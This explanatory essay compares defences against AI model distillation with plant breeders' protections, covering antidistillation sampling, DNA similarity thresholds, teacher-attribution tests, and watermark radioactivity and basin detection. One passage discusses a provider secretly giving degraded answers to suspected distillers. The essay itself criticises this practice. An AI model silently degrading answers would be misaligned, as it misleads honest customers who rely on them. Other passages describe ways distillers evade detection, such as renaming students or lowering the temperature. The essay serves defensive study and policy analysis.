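A provider could also leave a suspected distiller's access open but give it worse responses. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" in such cases. Inserting mistakes would be the simplest way, but a distiller can catch some of them by checking answers to mathematics problems or running code. DeepSeek discarded incorrect answers when it trained student models on R1's outputs. The agencies also report that Chinese laboratories try to detect countermeasures by testing the quality of what they collect.

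Mistakes in reasoning traces may do little damage to student models. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), by researchers at Berkeley, students trained on traces with wrong final answers scored only about 3% lower than those trained on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting the steps hurt the students much more, but such changes would also be easy to notice.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a less obvious method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). It shifts the teacher's token probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student trained on them:

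$$p'(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

Here $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for token $v$, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the interference. $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much training on $v$ would increase a student's error on some chosen set of tasks. The provider cannot examine the distiller's student, so it makes the estimate with a small model of its own:

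$$\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_S(v;\,\theta + \epsilon h) - \log p_S(v;\,\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

where $p_S$ is the small model's probability for the token, $\theta$ its parameters, $h$ the direction of change that increases its error fastest, and $\epsilon$ a small step. If a token becomes more likely as the small model gets worse, then training on that token should push a student in the same bad direction.

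In experiments on mathematics problems, students learned markedly less from these traces than from ordinary ones when the teacher was equally accurate in both cases. The drawback is that a higher $\lambda$ also makes the teacher less accurate, so paying customers receive worse answers. The provider has to run the small model alongside the teacher for every token, and the estimate may be poor if the distiller's student is very different. Hiding the trace avoids these problems, but antidistillation sampling could still be useful to a provider that wants customers to see the reasoning. (A watermark also changes a model's choice of tokens, but its purpose is to make a student identifiable.)

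Subtly altering answers is hard to justify when the provider is unsure who the customer is. A customer blocked by mistake can complain or go elsewhere, but one who receives secretly degraded answers may rely on them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* criticises Anthropic for silently withholding capabilities from some AI research, and expects the restriction to affect more people than Anthropic intends. When Fable detects distillation, by contrast, it passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user. This also warns the distiller, but that seems acceptable if it avoids misleading honest customers.

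### How breeders protect plants physically

Plant breeders had practical defences long before they had registered rights, and many still prefer them to a lawsuit. The simplest is to withhold the valuable plant, as Pioneer did with the parent lines of its maize hybrids. But a bag of hybrid seed usually contains a few seeds of the female parent, produced by accidental self-pollination, and a competitor can grow the seed and look for the odd, weaker plants. An encrypted reasoning trace has a similar weakness, since the provider sends the secret with the product and relies on nobody being able to use it.

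Keeping the whole model in-house works better. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. But a company earns much less from a model it offers to only a few customers. A seed company does not face quite the same choice, because its hybrids sell well while it keeps the parent lines to itself.

Breeders of apples and other fruit often allow only licensed nurseries to multiply their trees, and some license the growers and packers too. A model provider can similarly contract with a cloud company to resell access, or admit only customers whose identity it has checked. Licensing is harder to supervise for models than for orchards, where an inspector can count the trees, because a licensed customer can copy a million answers to another company without leaving anything for an inspector to see.

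Hybrid crops have some built-in protection against seed saving. At every position in the genome where the two parent lines differ, the hybrid has one version from each. When hybrid plants pollinate themselves or one another, on average only half of their offspring have both versions at a given position, and the rest have two copies of the same one. Maize owes much of its yield to having both versions, so a crop grown from saved seed is uneven and less productive. Farmers therefore have a good reason to buy new seed each year, even without a contract requiring it.

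A hosted model has this property only in part. One answer does not let the customer produce the next, so ordinary users have to keep coming back, like the maize farmer. But a distiller who collects enough answers can train a student that needs no further help from the teacher, and can then make unlimited perfect copies of it. The student will go out of date, which may bring the distiller back for the next teacher, but the provider cannot count on that if the student is good enough for its users.

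**Sterile seed** would have extended the protection of hybrids to crops such as wheat, cotton and soybeans, whose saved seed normally grows well. The US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, an American cotton-seed company, patented a method in 1998. The seller treats the seed with a chemical that sets off a series of genetic changes. The plant grows normally and produces a crop, but a toxin kills the embryos in its seeds as they mature. The farmer can therefore sell the harvest but not replant it.

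Critics called the sterile-seed technology "Terminator" and objected that it would hurt poor farmers who depend on saved seed. Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in 1999 not to commercialise sterile seed. In 2000 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field trials until there was better evidence about the risks, and no company has ever sold the technology.

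Antidistillation sampling is an attempt to do for text what sterility does for seed, by producing answers that are good to use but bad to train on. It is much weaker than sterile seed because a distiller can filter the answers, rewrite them or mix them with others before training, whereas a farmer could not have removed the toxin gene, which would have been in every seed. The objection to sterile seed also applies here, because a provider that used the method on everyone would make its answers worse training data for customers who have permission to train on them.

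## Measuring genetic similarity and setting a threshold

A breeder who cannot keep a plant away from competitors can still buy a suspect variety and send it to a laboratory. The laboratory may have to identify the plant or judge whether it was derived from another variety. Identification means checking whether a plant belongs to a particular variety, for example a protected potato that a farmer has planted without a licence. In a derivation dispute, the breeders agree that their varieties differ but disagree about whether one of them started from the other's plant and kept nearly all of its genome. Models raise the same two problems. Checking whether a website is secretly running a stolen copy of a model is identification, and checking whether a student model learned from that model is closer to judging derivation.

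DNA tests are very good at identifying a plant variety but much less reliable for showing whether it was derived from another. This is largely because plants inherit DNA partly by chance, which better laboratory work cannot change.

### How a laboratory makes a profile

A DNA profile lists the variants that a plant carries at a chosen set of markers. For AFLP markers, the laboratory cuts the DNA, attaches short known sequences to the ends of the fragments, copies a selection of them and sorts the copies by length, which produces a ladder of bands. AFLP gives many bands cheaply, but a band does not normally show where in the genome its fragment came from, or whether the plant has one copy of it or two.

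For each SSR marker, the laboratory copies a known stretch of repeating DNA and measures its length. Each length is a different variant, or allele, and gets its own letter. A potato has four sets of chromosomes, so it normally has up to four alleles at each marker. UPOV's *Determining a Threshold for Genetic Conformity in Potato Seedlings* (2014), a study by Alex Reid of the Scottish agency SASA, lists alleles D, G, L and M for the variety Agria at marker 1016. Its offspring Fontane has D, H, L and M.

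A chip can read thousands of SNPs, the single-letter markers, at once. A SNP usually has only two alleles, while the potato SSRs had 4 to 20 each. One SNP is therefore much less informative than one SSR, but the number of SNPs on a chip more than compensates.

### Turning two profiles into one number

The simplest measure for bands is the Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{c}{a + b - c}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of bands in the two profiles, and $c$ is the number they share. Suppose one variety has 50 bands, another has 49, and they share 48. They have 51 different bands between them, so $J$ is 48/51, or 0.94. The International Seed Federation (ISF), the seed industry's worldwide trade body, sets a threshold of 0.96 for lettuce and 0.6 for ryegrass. A similarity of 0.94 is just below the threshold for lettuce but far above the one for ryegrass.

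The Dice similarity, $2c/(a+b)$, gives shared bands more weight. The same two profiles score 96/99, or 0.97. Comparing that figure with the lettuce threshold would wrongly place the pair above it.

For maize, the ISF uses Rogers' distance, which in pure-breeding lines is the share of markers at which two lines carry different alleles. Similarity is one minus this distance. Heckenberger (2004), in *Identification of essentially derived varieties in maize (Zea mays L.)*, preferred this measure for SSR data partly because a line's distances from its two parents should add up to the distance between the parents.

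A suitable threshold also depends on the crop. In the potato profiles, Agria has 33 alleles across 12 markers and Fontane has 36. They share 27, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.64. An ordinary potato parent and its offspring would therefore exceed the ryegrass threshold.

### Identifying a variety

SASA has profiled more than 1,500 potato varieties. In a project partly funded by the EU's plant variety office, it compared about 900 of them at nine SSR markers. The project's estimate of the chance that two different varieties would match by accident was 1 in 2.8 million. The 900 varieties make about 400,000 pairs, so even one accidental match among them was unlikely. Reid expected accidental matches to be much more likely between varieties with similar ancestry.

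The researchers did find varieties with matching profiles, but most had an ordinary explanation. Asparges and Ratte, for example, were the same potato under different names in different countries. In other cases, somebody had mixed up two varieties and distributed one under the wrong name. With three more markers added, 23 pairs were more than 95% similar, and Reid attributed all of them to mutants or suspected mix-ups.

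King Edward and its red-skinned mutant, Red King Edward, also have identical profiles, although shoppers can tell them apart. The mutation is not at any of the markers, so the test cannot identify which of the two a sample comes from. In a dispute over derivation, however, identical profiles would be strong evidence that one came from the other.

A laboratory also cannot require a perfect match, because plants of the same variety often differ slightly. Yu and Chung report a study of 35 commercial soybean varieties in which 1.8% of SNPs varied within a variety on average, and 5% at most. Another study, of 322 closely related soybeans, suggested 96% SNP similarity as a workable threshold for distinctness.

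### Choosing the threshold

In *EDV*, a presentation for the ISF, Bruins (2010) describes two ways to set a similarity threshold for derivation. The upper-tail method measures the similarity of every pair of varieties already on the market and puts the threshold where only a small share of pairs exceed it. This requires no pedigree information, but it assumes that most marketed varieties are independent of one another, and some pairs will exceed the threshold even if all the varieties are independent. The other method is to take pairs whose breeding history is known and look for a level of similarity that separates the derived varieties from the rest.

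The lettuce threshold came from the upper tail of the distribution of similarities between varieties. Le Buanec (2003), in *Essential Derivation in Lettuce*, reports that among 35 greenhouse varieties, 20 of the 595 pairs, or about 3%, had a Jaccard similarity above 0.96 on AFLP markers. Members of the working group voluntarily disclosed the pedigrees of some of the closest pairs. These were sister lines, which breeders had selected separately from the same cross, and according to Le Buanec none was a case of essential derivation. At least three pairs of greenhouse sisters exceeded 0.96, so if the owner of one sister had accused the owner of the other, the accused owner would have had to mount a defense.

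Iceberg lettuces are more alike. The most similar 5% of iceberg pairs scored about 0.986 or higher, and the working group proposed no threshold for them because they varied too little. Yet according to Bruins, the ISF adopted a threshold of 0.96 in 2004 for all three types it had studied. At least 39 of the 351 iceberg pairs (11%) were above that. Some of those pairs may involve real copying, since the group noted one pair as possible copies. But an innocent iceberg breeder still seems much more likely to face a claim than an innocent breeder of greenhouse lettuce.

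The upper-tail method's main assumption, applied to AI models, would be that the models in the reference population had not learned from each other. Rawat and colleagues suspect that most leading models may have learned from each other. Known pedigrees are easier to get, because researchers can train student models on a teacher of their choice.

### The seed federation's figures

The ISF has set a separate threshold for each crop because crops differ in how much their varieties vary and in how breeders work with them. A ryegrass variety, for instance, is a population of plants that pollinate one another, whereas lettuce pollinates itself and its varieties are much more uniform.

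| Crop | Adopted | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | 2004 | 0.96 | Jaccard, AFLP |
| Oilseed rape | 2007 | 0.85 | Dice |
| Perennial ryegrass | by 2010 | 0.6 | Jaccard, SSR |
| Cotton | 2007 | two or more backcrosses, or shared parentage above 87.5% | pedigree |
| Maize | 2008 | 82%, with a second threshold at 90% | Rogers, SSR |
| Maize | 2014 | 91%, with a second threshold at 95% | Rogers, SNP |

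The ISF based its 87.5% figure for cotton on pedigree. It is the average share of the genome that a variety keeps after two backcrosses. UPOV's potato study lists it beside several DNA thresholds, but the ISF did not set a DNA threshold for cotton because the varieties were so alike genetically. The ISF also has figures for tomatoes, a Dice similarity of 0.78 or 0.80 depending on the type, but these help to show whether a competitor used someone's parent line to make a hybrid.

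All the rows except the first maize row still appear to be in force. ISF (2013) repeated the lettuce, oilseed rape, ryegrass and cotton figures unchanged. *ISF Views on the Process Related to the Revision of the EXN*, a magazine article by Khan Niazi from about 2021, lists thresholds for those four crops and maize. Seed World's *Hot Topics* adds guidelines for button mushrooms. The lettuce and oilseed rape thresholds are now rather old, given that the ISF originally planned to review them after five years.

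### Why the maize thresholds rose

Maize breeders were replacing SSRs with SNPs, and the two kinds of marker give different similarities for the same plants. Two unrelated lines often share a SNP variant by chance, because a SNP usually has only two variants. They are less likely to share an SSR allele. SNPs therefore make lines look more alike, and keeping the threshold at 82% would have exposed many more breeders to claims.

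The ISF's experts profiled the same maize lines with both SSR and SNP markers and fitted a straight line to the results. SNP distances were about half as large as SSR distances. The old threshold of 82% similarity allowed a distance of 18%, so the new one allows 9%, or 91% similarity. In the same way, 90% became 95%. The ISF adopted the new thresholds in Beijing in May 2014 (ISF, 2014). They were meant to be as strict as the old ones, despite the higher percentages.

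The ISF presumes no derivation when genetic similarity is below 91%. From 91%, the second breeder must show that the variety is not predominantly derived, and from 95% the ISF considers the similarity a strong indication that it is.

The new markers made the measurement more precise. ISF's *Identification of SNP Markers to Aid Assessment of Essential Derivation in Maize* (2014) reports a standard deviation of 0.004 for the chosen set of 3,072 SNPs and 0.031 for 163 SSRs. SNP distances are only half as large as SSR distances, so the SSR figure must be halved to about 0.016 for comparison, which means precision improved roughly fourfold.

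The markers will change again, so the ISF advises keeping seed of the lines it used to set the thresholds. Breeders can then measure the same plants with whatever technology comes next. A company that wanted to enforce a similarity threshold for models would need to preserve its reference models for the same reason.

### The potato crosses

To find a threshold for potatoes, Reid profiled roughly 1,000 seedlings bred from Agria and two of its offspring, Fontane and Ramos. Some came from crosses between two of the varieties, and others from fertilising Fontane or Ramos with its own pollen, which is called selfing. He then compared the siblings within each family. None was the parent of another, so if a pair's similarity exceeded a threshold and one sibling's owner accused the other's owner of copying, it would be a false alarm.

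At a threshold of 85%, the three crosses between varieties produced 28, 9 and 11 false alarms, each out of 16,000 to 19,000 pairs. The selfed families produced 193 and 473, or about 1% and 3% of their pairs. Leaving out the mutants and mix-ups, only six of the 400,000 pairs of marketed varieties were that similar. At 95%, the crosses between varieties produced no false alarms and the selfed families produced 2 and 8.

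Reid concluded that the right threshold depends on the type of cross. This is a problem in a dispute, because the rights holder is usually trying to find out the type of cross. Crossing Agria with Fontane or Ramos, which are both its offspring, amounts to a single backcross. But Reid's experiment included no repeated backcrosses, so it does not show how many varieties bred by repeated backcrossing a 95% threshold would miss.

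### How often the maize test is wrong

Heckenberger measured both kinds of error. He profiled 220 maize lines at 100 SSR markers. The lines formed 163 sets of three, each containing two parents and a line bred from them, so he could check the DNA results against known pedigrees.

A new line from an ordinary cross gets, on average, half of its genome from each parent. In Heckenberger's lines, one parent's estimated share ranged from 25% to 74%. A single backcross to one parent should raise that parent's average share to 75%, but the actual average was 66%, with a range of 51% to 80%. Heckenberger thinks breeders had picked the most vigorous plants, which tend to keep more of the other parent's DNA. A line with 70% of one parent's genome could therefore have come from either method.

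The similarity between the parents matters as well. If a new line gets a share $p$ of its genome from the initial variety, its expected distance from that variety is

$$d_{\text{new}} = (1-p)\,d_{\text{parents}}$$

where $d_{\text{parents}}$ is the distance between the initial variety and the other parent. A similarity of 82% means a distance of 0.18. If the parents differ at 60% of markers, a line reaches the threshold when $p$ is 70%. If they differ at only 40%, a $p$ of 55% is enough, and an ordinary cross can easily produce that. If they differ at 74%, which was the average for the European and American lines in the study, $p$ has to be 76%. A breeder who crosses similar plants is thus more likely to face a claim than one who brings in something new.

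The next table shows the share of lines that would exceed each threshold, grouped by how they were bred. Flint and dent are the two main types of European maize in the study, and the mixed lines came from crosses between European and American maize. Entries marked "at least" or "at most" are limits that follow from Heckenberger's figures for a neighbouring threshold.

| SSR similarity above | Type | Ordinary cross | One backcross | Two backcrosses |
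|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Flint | 3% | 72% | at least 99% |
| 80% | Dent | 1% | 39% | at least 72% |
| 80% | Mixed | 7% | 19% | at least 47% |
| 85% | Flint | 0% | 37% | 99% |
| 85% | Dent | 0% | 13% | 72% |
| 85% | Mixed | 1% | 7% | 47% |
| 90% | Flint | 0% | 7% | 75% |
| 90% | Dent | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| 90% | Mixed | at most 1% | 1% | 10% |

Whether these results are good depends on which lines the law should treat as essentially derived. Euroseeds, which represents European breeders, accepts in its *Concept of essentially derived variety (EDV)* (2024) that a variety is typically essentially derived after two or more backcrosses, but not after one. In its example, a breeder crossed a lettuce with another line and then backcrossed once to the original, producing a lettuce that looked the same but resisted more strains of downy mildew. Euroseeds would let that breeder sell the new lettuce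 freely.

By that standard, no line in the "one backcross" column should be flagged. The ISF's old threshold of 82% lies between the first two levels in the table, so it would have wrongly flagged between 37% and 72% of the flint lines in that column and between 13% and 39% of the dent ones. Raising the threshold to 90% removes most of these false alarms, but among lines with two backcrosses, the test then misses a quarter of the flint lines, 84% of the dent lines and 90% of the mixed ones. No single threshold works well for all three types, so Heckenberger recommended a separate one for each breeding pool.

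His figures for two backcrosses are rough because he had only 6 to 17 comparisons for each type. With his 100 SSRs, a measured distance of 0.20 had a standard error of about 0.04, so the true distance could reasonably have been anywhere from 0.12 to 0.28. The 150 SSRs that the ISF specified in 2008 should have been somewhat more precise.

More markers would shrink that error, but not the overlap between breeding methods. In *EDV in Corn*, Bohn, Frisch and colleagues (2007) simulated a nearly ideal case, in which the parents shared no marker alleles and the laboratory could read more than 200 informative markers. A threshold that flagged 5% of lines from ordinary crosses caught 91% of lines with one backcross. A stricter threshold, which flagged 0.1% of the ordinary lines, caught only half of the backcrossed ones. If both parents are available, Bohn and colleagues suggest setting the threshold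 by simulating many offspring of that particular cross. Often the other parent is unavailable, because the second breeder has no reason to hand it over.

Comparing the plants' appearance works even less well. Heckenberger grew 58 of the lines at three sites in Germany over two years and recorded characteristics such as height and yield. Both kinds of error were considerably more common than with DNA. Le Buanec found only a very weak correlation between DNA and visible characteristics in lettuce.

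The maize test is much better at the simpler task of detecting whether two lines are related. Among nearly 15,000 pairs of lines with no known common ancestor, no pair was more than 78% similar. A line above the 82% threshold was therefore almost certainly a relative of the initial variety, though the test could not show whether its breeder had backcrossed once, twice or not at all.

Euroseeds wants thresholds high enough to avoid unjustified lawsuits. Even a breeder who can prove independence has to spend time and money doing so, and the risk of being sued might discourage breeders from using competitors' varieties at all, which would weaken the breeder's exemption. Euroseeds has a good point, but a high threshold would also force the owner of the initial variety to find other evidence against most dent lines with two backcrosses.

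### What UPOV's members are working on

UPOV's *Molecular Techniques* (2025) reports that Chinese researchers presented a 92% threshold for wheat at a UPOV technical working party in Beijing in the spring of 2025. The threshold is based on at least 20,000 SNPs and on varieties commonly known to be essentially derived. Like the ISF's maize figures, it converts an older SSR threshold, so it may be more precise without being set at a better level. The ISF also presented a preliminary threshold for soybeans, which breeders were to check against their current programmes before seed associations considered adopting it.

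Other researchers are trying to reconstruct a plant's pedigree instead of relying on overall similarity. One Chinese method uses haplotype-tag markers, which combine neighbouring variants that plants tend to inherit together. The working party discussed its use for hybrids with three parent lines. This approach looks more promising for judging derivation than another similarity threshold, because knowing the parents would help to distinguish a backcross from an ordinary cross. But the Chinese method identified only 94% of samples correctly in tests, and a test on hybrids may not show how well it handles repeated backcrosses. The ISF is also developing a program that looks for a variety's ancestors in a collection of genetic profiles.

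The working party regarded a variety's pedigree and the breeder's method of selection as important evidence alongside DNA similarity.

UPOV also proposed working with the OECD and the International Seed Testing Association to develop common sets of markers for identifying varieties. The OECD's seed certification schemes approved the work in June 2025. Common markers for testing derivation would be useful too, since they could prevent disagreements like the one in Danziger v. Astée, where the two sides' tests gave very different similarity figures for the same two plants. But breeders' organisations are cautious about sharing the results, because a public database of profiles could reveal which plants each company breeds from.

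## Testing whether a suspect model learned from a particular teacher

A plant laboratory can work from a single seed, because every seed contains a whole genome. An examiner testing a model for unauthorised distillation may have much less to work with. If the developer offers the model only through a website, the examiner sees only text. Some programming interfaces also return the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and an open-weight release exposes the parameters as well. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all released open-weight models, so an American provider can often examine a suspect model thoroughly.

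Even full access to a suspect model does not directly show which teacher it learned from, because distillation copies no parameters. So most tests compare how the two models write, or how easily one predicts the other's writing. Picking the most likely teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether the suspect learned from any of them, but an accuser needs to know whether distillation happened at all.

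### Evidence from text alone

Models sometimes give a competitor's name when users ask what they are, but this is weak evidence that they learned from that competitor's model. A model learns what to call itself from its training text, and the public web contains many conversations in which ChatGPT or Claude introduces itself. A distiller can also hide the teacher's name by deleting such introductions from its data or fine-tuning the student to use a new name.

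Li and colleagues tried a method that uses adversarial prompts to make student models output their teacher's name. It identified none of nine students distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Those students had trained on code, mathematics, science and riddles, so they had little chance to learn the name.

Li and colleagues' method examines a model's internal routing. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues recorded which experts handled which subjects and which experts were used together, on the theory that a student model acquires these patterns from its teacher. An examiner with only a model's text cannot see its routing, so they built stand-ins by fine-tuning one copy of a 16-billion-parameter open model on the teacher's answers to 280 prompts and another copy on the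 suspect's answers. They then compared the routing in the two copies.

The test used nine pairs of 7-billion-parameter students. In each pair, one student had learned from R1 and the other had trained on the same subject without it. The method identified the R1 student in all nine pairs from text alone, and in eight of nine when it used the students' actual routing. Random guessing would get all nine right about once in 512 attempts. But an examiner in a real dispute has only one suspect model, with no matching undistilled model to compare it with.

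The method also did slightly better without access to the students' routing, which is odd. In the text-only version, both stand-ins start as the same model, so any difference in their routing must come from the text they trained on. The test may therefore be an indirect measure of how similar the texts are, rather than evidence that a student inherits its teacher's routing. A simpler classifier of writing style was right in seven of the nine pairs.

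### Comparing the suspect with its earlier version

If the examiner has access to the suspect's output probabilities, they can feed the suspect an answer that the teacher generated and check the probability it assigns to each token. A student that trained on the teacher's answers should assign them high probabilities.

A model may find a teacher's answers probable even if it never saw them, because some teachers write predictable text. Rawat and colleagues tried choosing the candidate teacher whose answers the student found most probable. This identified the correct teacher for 29% of the students taught by Llama 3.3 and for none of those taught by the other two teachers in the experiment.

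Their solution, published in July 2026, is to measure what changed since an earlier model from the suspect's own family, which they call the reference. For a teacher's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the score is

$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average negative log-probabilities per token under the reference and the suspect. A lower $\ell$ means that the model finds the text more probable. Suppose $\ell_S$ is 0.7 for teacher A's answers and 0.9 for teacher B's, so that A looks like the better match. If $\ell_R$ was 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B, the suspect has improved by 0.1 on A's answers and by 0.4 on B's, and B is the likelier teacher.

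Rawat and colleagues tested the method on 19 small students they had trained, with four candidate teachers, and on seven public models of up to 70 billion parameters that had learned from R1, with ten candidates. The method ranked the right teacher first for all 26 students. It worked without the distiller's prompts, and even programming prompts worked on students that had learned from mathematics. It did worse when the distiller had given the teacher unusual instructions about how to write its answers, identifying the teacher for only two of four students. This rose to three of four when the researchers gave each candidate teacher some of the student's answers to imitate.

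Deciding whether distillation had happened at all was harder. Rawat and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest-scoring candidate teachers and reported distillation only if the gap clearly exceeded a threshold on two separate sets of prompts. They set the threshold on some students and tested it on others. The test detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students they had trained, but in only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3, which does not write long reasoning traces. It also detected distillation in six of the seven public models.

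How often the test identified the wrong teacher depended on how the researchers set its threshold. They measured this by removing the true teacher from the list of candidates, so that any match would be wrong. The test made no false matches when they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but it made them in 5 of 19 cases when they used only students of different teachers. A provider could reduce this risk by distilling some students from its own model and using them to set the threshold.

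The method also depends heavily on reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues gave it only R1's final answers, it did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the public students. Outsiders see only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so they could not use the method reliably with Claude as a candidate teacher. Anthropic could, since it has the full traces, but nobody has shown that these would expose a student trained on the summaries.

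Some suspects have no suitable earlier version to use as a reference. For example, OpenAI has released no close predecessor of its open-weight GPT-OSS models, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model, and considered the result highly uncertain. The reference's training should also be similar to the suspect's. For a Llama student taught by GPT-OSS-120B, the test identified the right teacher with an instruction-tuned reference, but not with a base model from the same family.

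OpenAI's o1 and o3 provide an additional clue because they use unusually many characters from outside the basic English set, and their students learn to predict these characters. Rawat and colleagues compared how well each model predicted o1's text with those characters intact and with them replaced by codes. They found a larger difference for all four of o1's students than for any of the nine other models, but they treat this as a clue rather than proof because it rests on 100 prompts.

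### Training shadow models

In *Poster*, a preliminary study from October 2026, Chen and Du try to give an accusation of distillation a known error rate. They train "shadow" models to find out what distilled and independent suspects look like. Fifty shadows learned from the teacher's reasoning and 50 from reference answers to the same questions. All started from the same base model and went through the same training.

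They then measured how well each shadow predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. For each question $i$, this gives one distribution of scores for the distilled shadows and another for the independent ones. If the suspect scores $g_i$, the evidence from all the questions together is

$$\Lambda = \sum_i \log \frac{p_{\text{dist},i}(g_i)}{p_{\text{ind},i}(g_i)}$$

where the numerator and denominator show how likely that score would be for a distilled and an independent model. A single question reveals very little, because the two distributions overlap heavily. Adding up 500 weak clues separated the two groups completely.

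The final step produces a p-value, which estimates how often an independent model would score at least as high as the suspect:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of independent shadows scoring at least } \Lambda}{51}$$

The lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02. At that level, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones.

That perfect score comes from one teacher with 7 billion parameters and suspects with 3 billion. It also depends on the examiner knowing how the developer trained the suspect and on which questions. A provider that had already traced the right accounts might find the questions in its logs, but the training method would be harder to find out. The experiment included no suspects that had learned from a different teacher, so the test may partly detect training on any model's reasoning rather than on this teacher's in particular.

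The test can also be too expensive to run. To reach a p-value of 0.001, an examiner would need 999 independent shadow models, preferably the same size as the suspect. That is feasible if the suspect is small, but not if it has hundreds of billions of parameters.

Chen and Du also offer a version that needs no probabilities. It checks how often the suspect's top choice for the next token matches the teacher's, and it worked equally well in their experiment. However, the examiner must be able to supply the beginning of each answer, which an ordinary chat website may not allow.

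### What the parameters add

Shi and colleagues designed their test for open-weight students whose teachers are available only through an interface. They use the student's parameters mainly to find good test inputs. For image classifiers, they train a generator to produce pictures that the student labels with great confidence, since these are likely to reveal behaviour it learned from its teacher. They then show the same pictures to each candidate teacher and choose the one whose outputs are closest to the student's. This improved accuracy by 59.6% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, compared with the best earlier method.

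For models that generate images from text, they used an empty prompt instead and improved accuracy by 20%. They did not test language models. Their picture generator would need considerable changes to work on those models, because an algorithm can adjust a pixel gradually but not a word.

Parameters are much more useful for detecting whether the suspect is a modified copy of another model. A lightly fine-tuned copy's parameters stay close to the original's, much as Red King Edward's DNA profile matches King Edward's. A match would show that the suspect's developer had started from the other model's parameters, whether these were public or stolen. But the lack of a match would not rule out distillation.

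### Marking the teacher's answers

The tests above rely on similarities that nobody planned. A provider can also watermark its answers, so that a student trained on them picks up some of the pattern, but this doesn't help with answers that a distiller collected before the watermarking began. A breeder doesn't have to prepare in advance, because the DNA markers are already in her plants, and she can test even a variety that someone derived from hers ten years ago.

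A watermark uses small choices of wording, such as whether to write "big" or "large". In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. When several tokens would do, the model tends to choose one with a high $r$. The choices look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can recalculate $r$ for each token in the text and see that more of the values are high than chance would explain.

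A student trained on enough of this text learns to make some of the same choices after the same preceding tokens. Researchers call this radioactivity. Tom Sander and colleagues demonstrated it for language models in 2024 and built a test that needs only the suspect's text and the key. For the scheme just described, the test gives each token a score of $-\log(1-r)$, which averages 1 for a model that never learned from the marked text. Over 10,000 independent tokens, such a model's scores would total about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100. A total of at least 10,300, three standard deviations above that average, would occur by chance about once in 700 tries.

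The test counts a token only if the tokens before it also appear in a sample of the teacher's watermarked text, because the student could have learned the pattern only in contexts it had seen. Contexts repeat constantly when the watermark depends on one preceding token but much less often when it depends on three, which leaves the test fewer tokens to count. Providers still have a reason to prefer the longer context, since it generally makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out.

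### The watermark-basin test

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a different way to look for a watermark, using the model's parameters. The researchers first trained the same base model twice, once on a teacher's watermarked answers and once on its unmarked answers. Both versions learned the task, but their parameters moved in slightly different directions. The researchers then subtracted the change common to both, which left a small shift that only the watermark could explain.

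The researchers then changed the marked student's parameters by hand. A small step along the watermark's direction erased the signal, but the signal survived much larger steps along the task's direction. They call the region where the signal survives a watermark basin, and suggest that ordinary later training would tend to leave a student inside it. They mapped this region for only one student and one key.

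An examiner with only text cannot see these parameters, so the test estimates their direction in three steps:

1. The examiner takes a small model that has never seen the watermark, called the probe, and calculates how its parameters would have to change to make a given text more probable. This change is a gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The examiner averages the gradients for the suspect's answers to about 1,900 prompts. The provider also generates answers from the teacher under the true key and 999 decoy keys that it has never used with customers, and the examiner averages the gradients for each key.
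2. Most of each gradient reflects the subject and the format of the answers, which every model shares. The examiner runs 43 ordinary models on similar prompts, finds the 100 main directions in which their gradients vary, and removes those directions from all the averages.
3. The examiner measures how closely the rest of the suspect's gradient points in the same direction as the rest of each key's gradient, and ranks the true key among the decoys.

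With 999 decoys, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys scoring at least as high as the true key}}{1000}$$

If the suspect never learned from the marked text, the true key is one random key among 1,000 and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking above every decoy. If four decoys tie with it or rank above it, $p$ is 0.005.

Chang and colleagues ran this test on 1,200 student models for each context length, meaning the number of preceding tokens the watermark depended on. The students were of 24 kinds, with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, and all learned mathematics from a 14-billion-parameter version of R1. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of students when the context was one token and 45% when it was three. The 2024 method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

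Most of the students that the basin test missed had learned hardly any mathematics. But one 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 87% on a test of school mathematics after distillation, and the basin test detected only 24% of its copies with the three-token watermark. Chang and colleagues' conclusion that a student can escape detection only by failing to gain the ability being distilled is therefore too strong.

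The detection rate also depended on the teacher. In a separate experiment with the three-token watermark, the test detected 88% to 100% of students for three of the teachers, but only 30% for the largest, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

The distiller's settings affect both methods. Providers often let customers lower a model's temperature, which makes it choose its most probable words more often and leaves less room for a watermark. With the one-token watermark and a 1% false-positive rate, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the 2024 method's detection rate from 43% to 7%, while the basin test still detected every student. With the three-token watermark, the basin test's detection rate fell from 99% to 51%.

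The examiner also has to ask about the right subject, and sometimes a narrow part of it. For the one-token watermark at a 1% false-positive rate, the basin test detected all the students when it used new problems from the collection they had trained on. It detected 74% with a different set of competition problems, 14% with school mathematics, 5% with programming questions, and 1% with general conversation, which is no better than chance.

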